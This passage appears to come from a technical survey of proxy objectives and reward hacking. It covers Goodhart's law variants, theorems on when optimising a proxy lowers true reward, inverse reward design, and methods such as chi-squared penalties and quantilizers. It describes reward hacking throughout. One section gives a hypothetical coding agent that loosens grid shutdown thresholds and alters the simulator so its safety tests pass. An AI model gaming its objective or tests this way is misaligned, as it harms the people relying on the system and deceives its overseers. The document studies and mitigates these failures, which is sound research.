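Setting the weight 10 per cent too high raises the true cost by only 0.07 per cent, and doubling the weight raises it by 2.3 per cent. The slope of the true cost is zero at the best stopping point, so stopping e metres away adds only 1.1e² to the cost. The 10 per cent error moves the cart's stopping point by 0.76 metres, which adds 0.63.

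The same reasoning applies to other smooth costs. Let J be the true cost and J + εE the written one, where ε is small. The written cost is lowest where its slope, J′ + εE′, is zero. That point is about εE′/J″ away from the true optimum, where J″ is the curvature of the true cost, so the loss is about

½ J″ (εE′/J″)² = ε²(E′)²/(2J″).

This loss is second-order, meaning that it is roughly proportional to the square of the error. An error one tenth as large causes about one hundredth of the loss.

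The calculation relies on four assumptions:

- The true cost is smooth, and its lowest point lies inside the range of possible plans, not at a limit.
- The true cost curves clearly upwards around that point. If J″ is close to zero, a small error can move the plan a long way.
- The error is small. Leaving out a term is a 100 per cent error in its weight. Without its terminal cost, the cart never moves, and its true cost is 10,000.
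- The written cost has no lower point somewhere else, far from the intended plan.

When a controller chooses between separate plans, the loss can be as large as the error in the objective. Suppose the delivery robot's penalty for entering the cycle lane should be 100, but the designer writes 90, and the detour adds 95 seconds. The robot enters the lane, at a true cost of 100, when the detour would have cost 95.

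If the written cost is within e of the true cost for every plan available to the controller, the chosen plan's true cost is at most 2e higher than the best plan's, because the written cost can understate the chosen plan's true cost by at most e and overstate the best plan's by at most e. Serious harm is therefore possible only if the written cost is far from the true cost for some plan the controller can find. A designer who has compared the two costs only on ordinary plans can easily miss such a plan, because the optimiser looks for the plan with the lowest written cost, even if that plan is unusual.

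For the cart with a weight of 1.1, further optimisation eventually makes the outcome slightly worse. As a solver improves its plan, starting from one in which the cart stands still, the true cost falls from 10,000 to 909.1, then rises to 909.7 over the last 0.76 metres. In other systems the rise can be larger than the fall.

### Goodhart's law

In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". People now apply this idea, known as Goodhart's law, far more widely. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms that go by the name: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

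In the regressional case, the measure equals the goal plus noise. An engineer who simulates 1,000 controller settings and keeps the one with the best score will probably pick one that was partly lucky. If true quality and noise follow normal distributions with the same spread, a setting that scores 4 points above average has an expected true quality only 2 points above average. This happens with any inexact measure. The chosen setting is still better than most, so this kind of noise makes the result disappointing but not harmful.

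In the extremal case, optimisation pushes the system into conditions where the proxy no longer tracks the intended outcome as it did before. Suppose a van uses less fuel per kilometre as its speed rises from 30 to 60 kilometres per hour, and the designer extends that trend as a straight line. The controller then drives at top speed, where air resistance makes fuel use much higher. Measuring instruments can also become inaccurate in such conditions, as when a wind gauge reads too low above its design speed.

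The causal case arises when acting on a system breaks the link between measure and goal. The warm-air outlet that heats the thermometer is one example. Manheim and Garrabrant give another, in which the original relationship was understood correctly. Wind speed predicts a windmill's output, but a large group of windmills slows the wind. A controller that schedules a wind farm using wind measurements taken before the farm was built would therefore expect too much power.

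In the adversarial case, other people respond to the measure. If a grid controller pays factories to use less power than they did last week, a factory can waste power this week and earn money next week by returning to normal. Manheim and Garrabrant call one form of this the cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed them.

These mechanisms often occur together. Manheim and Garrabrant give simple models of them but don't measure how common or how harmful they are.

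### Rare but very large errors

The regressional case can make the outcome worse if the noise is occasionally very large. Suppose the engineer's simulator is accurate except for a bug that affects one setting in 1,000 and adds a random bonus of up to 100 points. True quality has a standard deviation of 1 point. If the engineer tests ten settings, the bug rarely matters, and the winner is about 1.5 points better than average. If the engineer tests 10,000, about ten settings have the bug, and the winner is usually the one with the largest bonus. Its true quality is barely above average, so the larger search has produced a worse controller. The overflow error that gave violent aircraft landings near-perfect scores was a bug of this kind.

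Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, worked out the general pattern. They describe a distribution as heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose a designer considers only options whose proxy score is above some threshold, and keeps raising the threshold. The outcome depends on the error, which is the difference between the proxy and the true value:

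- If the error is heavy-tailed and independent of the true value, whose own extremes are rarer, the average true value eventually returns to where it started.
- If the error's tail is light enough and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value keeps rising.

A very high proxy score can come from an excellent option or from a huge error in the proxy. If the error is heavy-tailed, the huge error is the more likely explanation. Kwa and colleagues also prove that such errors can make a penalty for departing from a trusted policy ineffective, though they say this is not inevitable.

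The researchers looked for heavy tails in two reward models, which are programs trained to score text roughly as a person would. The scores of 16,000 generated texts looked light-tailed. One model's scores for random text also looked light-tailed, while the other's were ambiguous. This is mildly reassuring, but a light-tailed score does not prove that the error is light-tailed, and the researchers think the error is probably not independent of quality. The errors in a simulator or a hand-written cost can also be quite different from those in a trained model.

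Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the extreme form of the problem. But a cap of 5 points would not fix the engineer's search, because most of the settings with the bug would tie at 5 and the best setting without it would score about 4. The engineer would have to investigate implausibly high scores.

### How often the true reward falls

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) measured how often more optimisation does harm in small simulated environments. These were grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, grids with a cliff where an agent near the edge could slip and fall, branching trees, and environments with random transitions and up to 512 states.

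For each environment, they drew two rewards at random, treated one as the true reward, and mixed the two in different proportions to create proxies at various distances from it. Each run used ten proxies, and the experiment produced 30,400 data points.

The experiment varied how hard the agent optimised the proxy (the optimisation pressure) by adding randomness to its choices. At zero pressure the agent acts at random, and at full pressure it follows the best policy for the proxy. The true reward is scaled so that the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1. The drop is the highest true reward at any pressure minus the true reward at full pressure. If the true reward rises to 0.8 and ends at 0.65, the drop is 0.15.

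A drop occurred in 19.3 per cent of cases, counting drops of any size, and small drops were much more common than large ones. In a follow-up with random environments, the average drop was only about 2 to 3 per cent of the range between the worst and best policies. Drops tended to be larger when the proxy was further from the true reward and when the agent gave more weight to later rewards. The number of states made no clear difference.

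Designers can't use this percentage to estimate how often a real cost will fail, because nobody writes a cost by mixing the right one with random numbers. The experiment does show that the effect doesn't require an unusual environment, a simulator bug or an opponent. Pan and colleagues found that five of their nine proxies were harmful, some of them causing abrupt changes, but that proportion isn't an estimate of how often real costs fail either.

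### Why the true reward rises and then falls

Karwowski and colleagues explain the drop geometrically. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. The total reward is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state. The achievable frequencies form a shape with flat faces, and each reward function has a direction in which its total rises fastest.

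A two-dimensional example shows what happens. A maintenance robot has ten hours to divide between cleaning and inspecting. An hour of cleaning is worth 1 and an hour of inspecting is worth 2, but the proxy counts only cleaning. The robot starts with two hours of cleaning, five of inspecting and three idle:

| Stage | Cleaning | Inspecting | Idle | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 12 |
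| No idle time left | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 15 |
| Proxy at its highest | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

At first the robot fills its idle time with cleaning, and both rewards rise. Once it has used all ten hours, it is at a boundary of the feasible set and can increase the proxy only by moving along that boundary, swapping inspecting for cleaning. Each swapped hour adds 1 to the proxy and takes 1 from the true reward, and the final plan is worse than the one the robot started with.

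Reaching the boundary doesn't always make the true reward fall. If an hour of inspecting were worth only 0.5, each swap would raise the true reward as well as the proxy. The outcome depends on the angle between the directions of the two rewards. In this example, the true reward falls along the boundary if the angle is more than 45 degrees. The angle is about 63 degrees when inspecting is worth 2, and about 27 degrees when it is worth 0.5.

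In a larger problem, the agent reaches one boundary after another and changes direction each time. Karwowski and colleagues prove that if the agent always takes the steepest path, the proxy reward it gains per unit of distance never increases. The path turns further from the direction in which the proxy increases fastest, so the true reward becomes more likely to fall as optimisation continues.

### When to stop optimising

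The geometry also suggests when to stop optimising. Suppose the designer doesn't know the true reward but is confident that its direction is within an angle θ of the proxy's. (The angle between the two is one of the STARC measures described earlier.) Karwowski and colleagues stop at the first step where the proxy's gain per unit of distance moved falls below sin θ times the fastest possible rate.

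In the example, the robot gains 1 per unit of distance at first. On the boundary it gains 5 over a distance of about 7.1, or 0.71 per unit. If θ is 63 degrees, sin θ is 0.89, which is more than 0.71, so the robot stops at the boundary with a true reward of 15.

Karwowski and colleagues prove that the true reward cannot fall before the stopping point, provided θ is large enough. If the rate of gain never increases along the path, stopping there also gives the best worst-case result across all true rewards whose angle to the proxy is within θ. In their experiments, the stopping rule prevented every drop in true reward.

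However, the rule often stops too soon. If inspecting is really worth 0.5 and the designer still allows for 63 degrees, the robot stops with a true reward of 7.5 instead of a possible 10. In the experiments, the average loss was about 10 per cent of the true reward in random environments, 20 per cent in trees, 30 per cent in ordinary grids and 44 per cent in grids with a cliff. Since fewer than one case in five had a drop to prevent, the rule makes most sense when a drop would be very serious.

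If the designer's θ is too small, the result can be as bad as with no stopping rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from a slow but reliable source of judgement, such as an expert. They also propose asking for more information about the true reward whenever the rule would otherwise end the optimisation.

### Can a proxy be completely safe?

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) looked for proxies that can never be improved at the expense of the true reward. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if the two rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. An agent can then raise the proxy while lowering the true reward by switching from one of these policies to the other.

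In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot follows a fixed list of rooms, because the kitchen it ignores is worth no more than either room it counts.

This changes if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic every time scores 1 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. Cleaning the kitchen every time and the attic half the time scores 0.5 on the proxy and 1.5 on the true reward. The two rewards now rank these policies in opposite orders, so the proxy is hackable.

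Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. They call two reward functions unhackable if switching to a policy with a higher expected score on one never lowers the expected score on the other. If an agent can use any stochastic policy, this holds only when both functions rank all policies in the same order, or when one of them scores all policies equally. Restricting the agent to policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy does not remove the problem.

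If the list of policies is finite, however, there is always an unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently from the true reward but never reverses a preference, provided the policies' visit frequencies do not all lie on one line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) added this condition as a correction to the earlier result. With only two policies, for example, the frequencies always lie on one line, and any reward that distinguishes the policies either agrees with the true ranking or reverses it.

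Even the cart with a weight of 1.1 has a hackable cost by this definition, although the error adds only 0.07 per cent to the true cost. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict and that a hackable reward may never cause harm. The definition also counts pairs of policies in which the better one scores so badly on the proxy that an optimiser would never find it. The theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee for imperfect proxies but doesn't measure how dangerous any of them is. The researchers recommend using a learned reward to obtain a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deployment.

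### Leaving out part of a shared resource

The maintenance robot could lose only a limited amount, as could the controller that used squared thrust as a proxy for fuel. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, set out conditions under which the loss has no limit:

1. People care about several attributes of the world, and more of each is better.
2. The attributes compete for limited resources, so beyond some point more of one means less of another.
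3. The robot's objective covers only some of the attributes and never changes.
4. The robot keeps optimising until it has pushed that objective as high as it can go.
5. Any sufficiently extreme change to the world is either impossible or makes it worse than any given standard. This can happen, for example, when each extra unit of an attribute is worth less than the one before.
6. At least one omitted attribute can fall very low.

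Under these conditions, the total value eventually falls below any chosen level if the omitted attribute can fall far enough. As long as the robot can reduce an omitted attribute, it can use the freed resources to gain a little more of something its objective includes, however bad the exchange is for people.

For example, suppose 10 units are divided between two attributes, and an amount s of either is worth −e^(−s). At 5 units each, the total value is about −0.01. A robot whose objective includes only the first attribute moves units from the second to the first, and when the second reaches zero, the total value is about −1. If the second can go into debt, as a bank balance can, the total value falls to about −148 at a debt of 5 and −22,000 at a debt of 10.

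Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own example is a recommendation system that affects advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16, and none can go below zero. If the system optimises only revenue and engagement, the total first rises to 20, when all four equal 5, then falls to 14.1 as diversity and well-being reach zero. Here the sixth condition fails, so the loss has a limit, but the final total is still lower than the starting one.

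Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider cases where some of the conditions don't hold. If the robot must keep every omitted attribute at its starting level, a suitable proxy rises only when the true value rises. This constraint is easy to write in a model, but a designer who forgot an attribute may not know to protect it.

Alternatively, people can update the objective at regular intervals. They include the attributes that currently add the most value per unit of resource, then choose again as conditions change. In the recommendation example, revenue and engagement are the right choice at the start, and the designer should stop the robot or change the objective when all four attributes reach 5. This works only if the robot wastes nothing, changes the world slowly compared with the updates, and leaves people able to make those updates. If the robot may waste resources freely, the only way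 to rule out a loss is to switch it off at once.

### A fixed objective and a very capable agent

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) make a related argument without assuming that the attributes share a resource. They consider objectives that depend only on outcomes, not on the actions that lead to them. Such objectives are attractive because a designer can reward an agent for curing a disease without knowing how to cure it.

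Marklund and colleagues compare two kinds of ignorance. A humanoid robot with an untrained controller will probably just fall over, which is useless but fairly harmless. An extremely capable robot that maximises a reward unrelated to what people want may rearrange the world into a state that scores well but that people would hate. They expect the second result to be far worse, and define a catastrophe as a result below a safety threshold set somewhere between the two.

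The argument then needs these premises:

1. The designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about its environment.
2. The agent learns exactly how the environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.
3. The true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so knowing that one outcome is good says nothing about any other.
4. Which results the agent can bring about is unrelated to which of them people want.

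From these, Marklund and colleagues derive a minimum for the information about the true reward that a safe proxy must contain. In a simplified case where each outcome is either good (worth 1) or bad (worth 0), it is

bits needed ≥ (1/p) × [b log₂(b/a) + (1 − b) log₂((1 − b)/(1 − a))],

where p is the probability that the agent can attain a given outcome, a is the share of outcomes that are good, and b is the safety threshold.

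Suppose one outcome in 1,000 is good, the threshold is 0.5, and each outcome has one chance in a million of being attainable. The bracket is then about 4 bits, so the proxy needs at least 4 million bits. The designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes the agent will be able to attain, so the proxy has to work like a very long contingency plan that ranks a good outcome first in each possible set.

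Marklund and colleagues illustrate the danger with a coding agent that manages software for a power grid. Its objective depends on the number of outages and whether the code passes simulated safety tests. The agent reduces outages by loosening the thresholds for protective shutdowns, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. A less capable agent couldn't do this because its changes wouldn't be accepted. The designer can fix any one loophole after noticing it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many to list in advance.

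### How strong are the premises?

The information bound depends heavily on numbers that nobody has measured. Four million bits is half a megabyte, which is less than many photographs. If each outcome has only one chance in a trillion of being attainable, the minimum rises to about 500 gigabytes. Marklund and colleagues suggest that the coding agent might need millions or billions of terabytes, because describing even one outcome in full might take a terabyte. But the designer only has to identify a safe outcome. By their calculation, that takes about 10 bits if one outcome in 1,000 is safe, and it takes terabytes only if safe outcomes are almost unimaginably rare.

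The independence premise is also too strong for most real preferences. Someone who dislikes a blackout on Monday will dislike one on Tuesday. Marklund and colleagues partly allow for this by grouping outcomes so that those in a group have the same value, while the values of different groups remain independent. They argue that the bound can stay large, but for this result they assume that an agent can attain either all the outcomes in a group or none. If the group is "the power stays on", a capable agent can probably attain at least one outcome in it under almost any conditions. The factor 1/p is then close to 1, and the bound is only a few bits.

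The designer can also often correct a cost after seeing the behaviour it produces. The theorems of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell and of Marklund and colleagues both assume a fixed objective. Marklund and colleagues expect continual updating to help but leave open how much. Updating is easier for a recommendation system than for a spacecraft that must brake in the next minute, and it does little good if the first serious mistake is irreversible.

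Real controllers also fall well short of maximising their objectives exactly. A truck's planner whose model contains only positions and speeds cannot plan to alter the simulator that tests it, because its model doesn't include that action. Marklund and colleagues note that many AI systems stop training early and then run with fixed parameters, so they don't explicitly optimise an objective while in use. The researchers leave for later work the question of whether such systems might still act as if they did.

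Their paper also has a more encouraging result, called Goldilocks' law. They limit the agent's capability by penalising it for moving away from the best policies available to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the true reward. If some of those policies are really better than others, there is a proxy with very little information that, combined with a suitable limit on optimisation, does better than no optimisation. The maintenance robot follows this pattern. Its true reward is 12 before it optimises, 15 if it stops at the boundary and 10 if it continues to the end. The theorem proves that a useful limit exists, but the designer cannot use it to find that limit without some knowledge of the true reward.

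## Can the intended objective be inferred, and can a controller allow for being wrong about it?

To correct a cost, or to decide how far to optimise it, the designer needs information about the intended objective that the written cost does not contain. People give such information whenever they act, including when they write a cost, because they wrote it for particular conditions and accepted the behaviour it produced there.

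### Which costs fit the behaviour?

In 1964 Rudolf Kalman asked whether a linear feedback rule already in use is the best rule for some quadratic cost and, if so, for which costs. Engineers call this the inverse problem of optimal control, because the usual problem is to find the best rule for a given cost. Researchers in the 1960s applied it to people steering by hand, assuming that a human operator tries to optimise something.

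For the earlier regulator, the best gain is √(q/r), so an observer who measures a gain of 2 can conclude that q/r is 4, but cannot tell whether q and r are 4 and 1 or 400 and 100. The scale matters only when the designer adds a term to the inferred cost. A noise penalty with a weight of 10 would dominate the cost if the weights were 4 and 1, but would hardly affect it if they were 400 and 100.

Some rules are not optimal for any sensible cost. For the earlier system that drifts away when left alone, x′ = ax + u, the best gain is a + √(a² + q/r). Solving for the weights gives

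q/r = k(k − 2a).

With a = 1, a gain of 3 corresponds to a ratio of 3. A gain of 1.5 also brings the deviation back to zero, but it corresponds to a ratio of −0.75, which would mean the operator likes deviations. An operator with that gain is probably minimising a different kind of cost, or minimising this one badly.

In larger systems, behaviour leaves more than the scale of the cost undetermined. Suppose a mass has position p and speed v, and the running cost is p² + v² + u². Adding the term pv to this cost does not change the best rule over an unlimited horizon. The product pv is half the rate at which p² changes, so over time it adds half the final p² minus half the initial p². This amount is the same for every plan that brings the mass from the same starting position to rest at zero, so an observer cannot tell from the behaviour whether the term is there. Potential-based shaping leaves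 the best rule unchanged for the same reason.

Inverse reinforcement learning extends Kalman's question to rewards in general by looking for a reward that would make the observed behaviour a good policy. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000 and pointed out that a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, since every policy is then optimal. An observer who sees only the best behaviour will miss rescaling and shaping of the reward, as well as any other change that leaves the same choices optimal, including any change to the value of things that did not come up.

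Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, show why this matters when conditions change. A traveller would pay $5 extra to avoid a stop and $3 extra to avoid an overnight flight. These three flights fit their example:

| Price | Stop | Overnight | Price plus what she would pay to avoid the drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | yes | yes | $14 |
| $7 | no | yes | $10 |
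| $8 | yes | no | $13 |

She buys the $7 flight. A program that has watched her can explain the purchase solely by a dislike of stops. The next day it has to choose between two non-stop flights, one overnight for $5 and one in daytime for $7. It buys the overnight flight, although she would have preferred the daytime one by a dollar, even after counting the higher fare.

Mistakes can reveal more than perfect choices do, because how often people make them depends on how much better one option is. Suppose people choose each option with a probability proportional to e to the power β times its value, where β measures how reliably they pick the better one. If someone picks one flight over another 88 per cent of the time, the difference in value is 2 if β = 1 and 4 if β = 0.5, but an observer can't determine β from the choices alone. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a stronger version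 of this in 2018. They showed that behaviour alone cannot separate a person's preferences from their errors, even if the observer favours simple explanations, so some assumption about how people make mistakes has to come from elsewhere.

### The written cost as evidence

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues apply this kind of inference to the reward function itself. A designer tests a reward in certain environments and keeps it because the robot behaves well there. The reward is therefore evidence about which behaviour is good in those environments, but much weaker evidence about which is good elsewhere.

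The method needs a model of the designer. It assumes that

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V),

where V is the average true reward of the behaviour that the written reward produces in the training environment. A designer with a high β nearly always writes a reward that works well in training, and one with β = 0 writes rewards at random. The robot starts with a prior probability for each possible true reward, multiplies it by this likelihood (scaled so that the probabilities of all the rewards the designer could have written sum to 1), and gets a new probability for each.

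Suppose a robot can reach its target by a dirt path, which costs 10, or across grass, which costs 6 if crossing is harmless and 18 if it damages the grass. The designer could have written a reward that led to either route, but chose one that leads to the dirt path. With β = 0.5, the probability of that choice is 0.12 if crossing is harmless and 0.98 if it isn't. If the two cases were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the designer wants to protect the grass is now 0.89.

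Lava was not on the training map, so the written reward produces the same behaviour in training whatever the designer thinks of lava. The likelihood is therefore the same for every possible value of lava, and the robot's beliefs about it do not change, even if the written reward gives lava a weight of zero.

This also accounts for some deliberate differences between the written and intended objectives. For example, the surrogate costs of Jain and colleagues gave odd weights to a planner with a short horizon. The likelihood depends on the behaviour those weights produced, so they need not mislead the inference as long as it uses a correct model of that planner.

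### Planning for the worst plausible reward

The robot still has to decide what to do about its uncertainty. Suppose each square gives a reward of −1, a route through one square of lava is 4 squares long, and a way round is 8. The robot thinks the lava is equally likely to add an extra −10, 0 or +10. If it maximises the average reward, it goes through the lava, because the lava adds zero on average and the totals are −4 for the short route and −8 for the long one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that averaging ignores the uncertainty altogether.

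Their planner instead scores each route by its worst result across the sampled rewards and picks the route with the highest score. Lava could bring the short route down to −14, so the robot takes the detour, which scores −8.

Adding the same amount to every score under one candidate reward can change the choice of a worst-case planner, though it would not change an ordinary planner's. Suppose one candidate gives left 5 and right 3, and another gives left 0 and right 1. The worst cases are 0 for left and 1 for right, so the planner goes right. Adding 10 to both of the second candidate's scores changes no preference, but the worst cases become 5 and 3, and the planner goes left. The designer must therefore fix a point at which all the candidates agree. If that point is the robot's starting position, the robot tends to stay put when it is very uncertain. The point that worked best in the researchers'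 comparison was the average of what the written reward had produced in training, which makes the robot fall back on familiar behaviour.

The tests of inverse reward design used simulated grids. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test maps also had 5 per cent lava. In the simplest version, the robot had a separate signal for each terrain. In another, it had two sensors that agreed in training, but one registered lava as grass and the other registered it as the target. The robot that took the written reward literally often drove onto lava, while the one using inverse reward design reliably avoided it.

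A harder version replaced the terrain signals with 50 numbers per square, and the designer had no category for lava. The method still worked well when the reward was a linear function of those numbers. It did much worse when the designer had first trained a classifier to label each square as dirt, grass or target. The classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target, and the inference had to work from these labels, which no longer contained the relevant information.

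### What the inference takes for granted

The formula assumes that a designer's errors are random, and rarer the more harm they do in training. Real errors can be systematic, as when some participants in Booth and colleagues' study forgot that rewards add up. Under a model of random error, the reward that kept the agent at the water would count as evidence that the designer wanted it to keep drinking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list biased designers as a subject for later work.

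The true reward, or something close to it, must also be among the candidates. If the robot describes terrain only by the red, green and blue values of each square, there may be no linear reward that penalises lava and allows dirt. Mindermann and colleagues tested what happens when this assumption fails by giving the simulated designer a true reward that depended on pairs of features, while the inference considered only rewards linear in single features. The inference ended with almost no uncertainty about the reward, but the robot still did badly in new environments. This failure is worse than ordinary uncertainty because it also removes the planner's reason to act cautiously.

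A worst-case planner can also be too cautious. It avoids everything unfamiliar, so it would go round a pot of gold as well as a pool of lava. A car that did this would hardly move on a road where something new appears every few minutes. Scoring a candidate reward is also computationally demanding, because it requires knowing how the robot would behave under every reward the designer could have written. The researchers used approximations, but each still requires solving a planning problem.

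### Asking the designer to choose

A robot that can ask questions need not avoid everything it is unsure about. Mindermann and colleagues have the designer choose between a few candidate rewards at a time. For the traveller, one question could offer these two:

- Count only the price. This reward buys the $6 flight.
- Count the price and add $3 for an overnight flight. This one buys the $8 flight.

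Neither counts stops, and neither buys the flight she wants. Both flights have a stop, but she prefers the $8 one to the overnight one, which is $2 cheaper. The program learns from this that avoiding a night in the air is worth more than $2 to her. It could not have learned that from her purchase of the best flight.

The program chooses questions by how much information it can expect to gain from the answer, which is high when it cannot predict the answer but predicts that the designer will answer reliably. In another type of question, the program fixes most of the weights and the designer sets one or a few of the others.

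The researchers tested this on a choice among 100 flights with 20 features each, and on a 10-by-10 grid with 20 objects to approach or avoid. They measured how much true reward the robot lost in 100 new environments. Small sets of candidates outperformed ordinary inverse reward design after as few as five answers, even when the questions were picked at random. Well-chosen questions did even better and often identified the true reward completely.

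The designers in these tests were simulated, and their answers followed the same formula that the inference assumed, with the same β. The experiments therefore show how much can be learned from the questions when the designer fits the model. A real person may find it hard to say which of two unfamiliar, mediocre plans is worse. The method also cannot learn the value of a feature that never appears in the training environment, so somebody still has to think of including lava there.

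### Staying close to behaviour that already works

Another approach keeps the written reward but limits how far the controller may depart from a policy that people already trust. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from the idea that designers pick a proxy by imagining typical behaviour and choosing something that correlates with the goal under that behaviour. For example, average speed is a reasonable measure of traffic flow while people drive as usual, but not when an automated car parks on the slip road.

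A proxy is r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r, with r above zero, over the states and actions that a reference policy visits. Under this definition, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. The correlation depends on whose behaviour is measured. Average speed had no positive correlation with the true reward across Pan and colleagues' trained agents, but under ordinary human driving it is clearly correlated with short commuting times.

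Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)].

Both gains are relative to the reference policy and measured in standard deviations of the reward under that policy. χ² (chi-squared) measures how much the two policies differ in how often each state and action occur together. It is calculated by dividing the new policy's frequency for each state-action pair by the reference policy's, averaging this ratio over the new policy's behaviour, and subtracting 1.

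Suppose the reference policy spends 1 per cent of its time in some group of states, and the new policy spends 50 per cent there but is otherwise the same. Then χ² is about 24. If r = 0.8, the proxy has to rise by at least 2.95 standard deviations before the formula guarantees any true improvement. If r = 0.4, it has to rise by 4.51. The largest possible rise for a change of this size is √χ², or 4.92, so a proxy this weak has to rise by nearly the maximum before the formula guarantees an improvement.

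The researchers turned the formula into a training method that subtracts a multiple of √χ² from the proxy reward. They compared it with a penalty on differences in the actions chosen in each state, which is common in training language models. Three of the environments came from Pan and colleagues. In the glucose task, health is now the true reward, and the proxy favours saving money on insulin. The fourth is a small grid where a robot waters tomatoes, and the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, from where every tomato appears watered. The table gives the true reward, and higher is better:

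| Environment | Reference policy | Proxy alone | Penalty on actions | Penalty on χ² | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.4 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Covid | −12.3 | −29.6 | −12.2 | −11.2 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Agents trained on the proxy alone did far worse than the reference policy in every case. Agents trained on the same proxies with the χ² penalty did better than the reference policy. They achieved about 85 per cent of the improvement available from training on the true reward in the traffic and glucose tasks, but only about 11 per cent in the Covid task.

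The glucose results show why penalizing a policy for choosing different actions from a reference policy can fail. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step chooses nearly the same actions as the reference policy, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. A penalty based on the states the system reaches detects this drift.

These figures use the best penalty weight for each method, which the researchers found by looking at the true reward. A designer with a real task could not do that. The designer could calculate a weight from the formula, but would need to know r, and measuring r requires some true rewards to compare with the proxy. The designer also needs a good reference policy, because the guarantee is only that the new policy does no worse than the reference.

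### Every reward with the same correlation

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, combine this idea with worst-case planning. Their agent considers every reward whose correlation with the proxy under the reference policy is r, and maximises its result under the worst of them. The worst case has a formula. In the same units as before, the agent maximises

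r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (proxy gain)²).

In the example with χ² of 24 and r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 4.5 guarantees a true gain of 2.4 by this formula and 1.9 by the earlier one. Both formulas turn positive at a proxy gain of 2.95. Above that, the new formula gives a larger guarantee, but both guarantee improvement for the same policies.

In the five test environments, the worst-case agents did better than the earlier method on worst-case reward and stayed competitive on the true reward. The first result is weaker evidence, because worst-case reward is what these agents maximise. A broader test in the traffic and Covid environments used 1,000 possible true rewards drawn at each of several correlations. The worst-case agents usually had a higher average reward with less variation, although each had been trained with a single value of r.

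Part of the improvement came from better measurement. Neither method can calculate χ² directly, so both train a second network to estimate how much more often the new policy visits each state than the reference policy does. In the earlier implementation, that network got few updates, and the agents still went to places the reference policy never visited, where the correlation puts no limit on how bad the true reward could be. When Liu and colleagues trained the network more thoroughly, the earlier method also made fewer such visits and did better in the worst case.

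They also tried a version that assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. It shows which feature the policy is most exposed to, so a designer can see where to improve the proxy. Its advantage shrank when the true reward included features missing from the list, a weakness it shares with inverse reward design.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet found a principled way to choose r. They searched over several values and used values ranging from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. If the chosen r is higher than the real correlation, the true reward may lie outside the set, where the guarantee does not cover it.

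### Picking at random from the good options

A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), limits optimisation more simply. The abstract in MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a program that maximises its stock market winnings and might cause a crash because its objective counts only money.

The designer starts with a base distribution of actions or plans, such as those people have used. The program ranks them by the written score, keeps the top fraction q, and picks from these at random in proportion to how common they are in the base distribution. With q = 1 it imitates people, and as q approaches zero it becomes an optimiser limited to things people have done.

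The quantilizer makes no plan more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. So if people's plans cause an average harm of k that the written score does not count, the quantilizer's plans cause an average of at most k/q.

This could help the earlier engineer, whose best-scoring setting out of 10,000 usually scored well because of a simulator bug. The bug affects one setting in 1,000, so if the engineer picks at random from the top 1 per cent, about one pick in ten has the bug, and the average true quality is about 2.4 points above the mean. If the engineer picks from the top 0.1 per cent, nearly every pick has the bug, and the average falls to about 0.2 points above the mean. To choose a good q, the engineer needs to know roughly how rare such bugs are.

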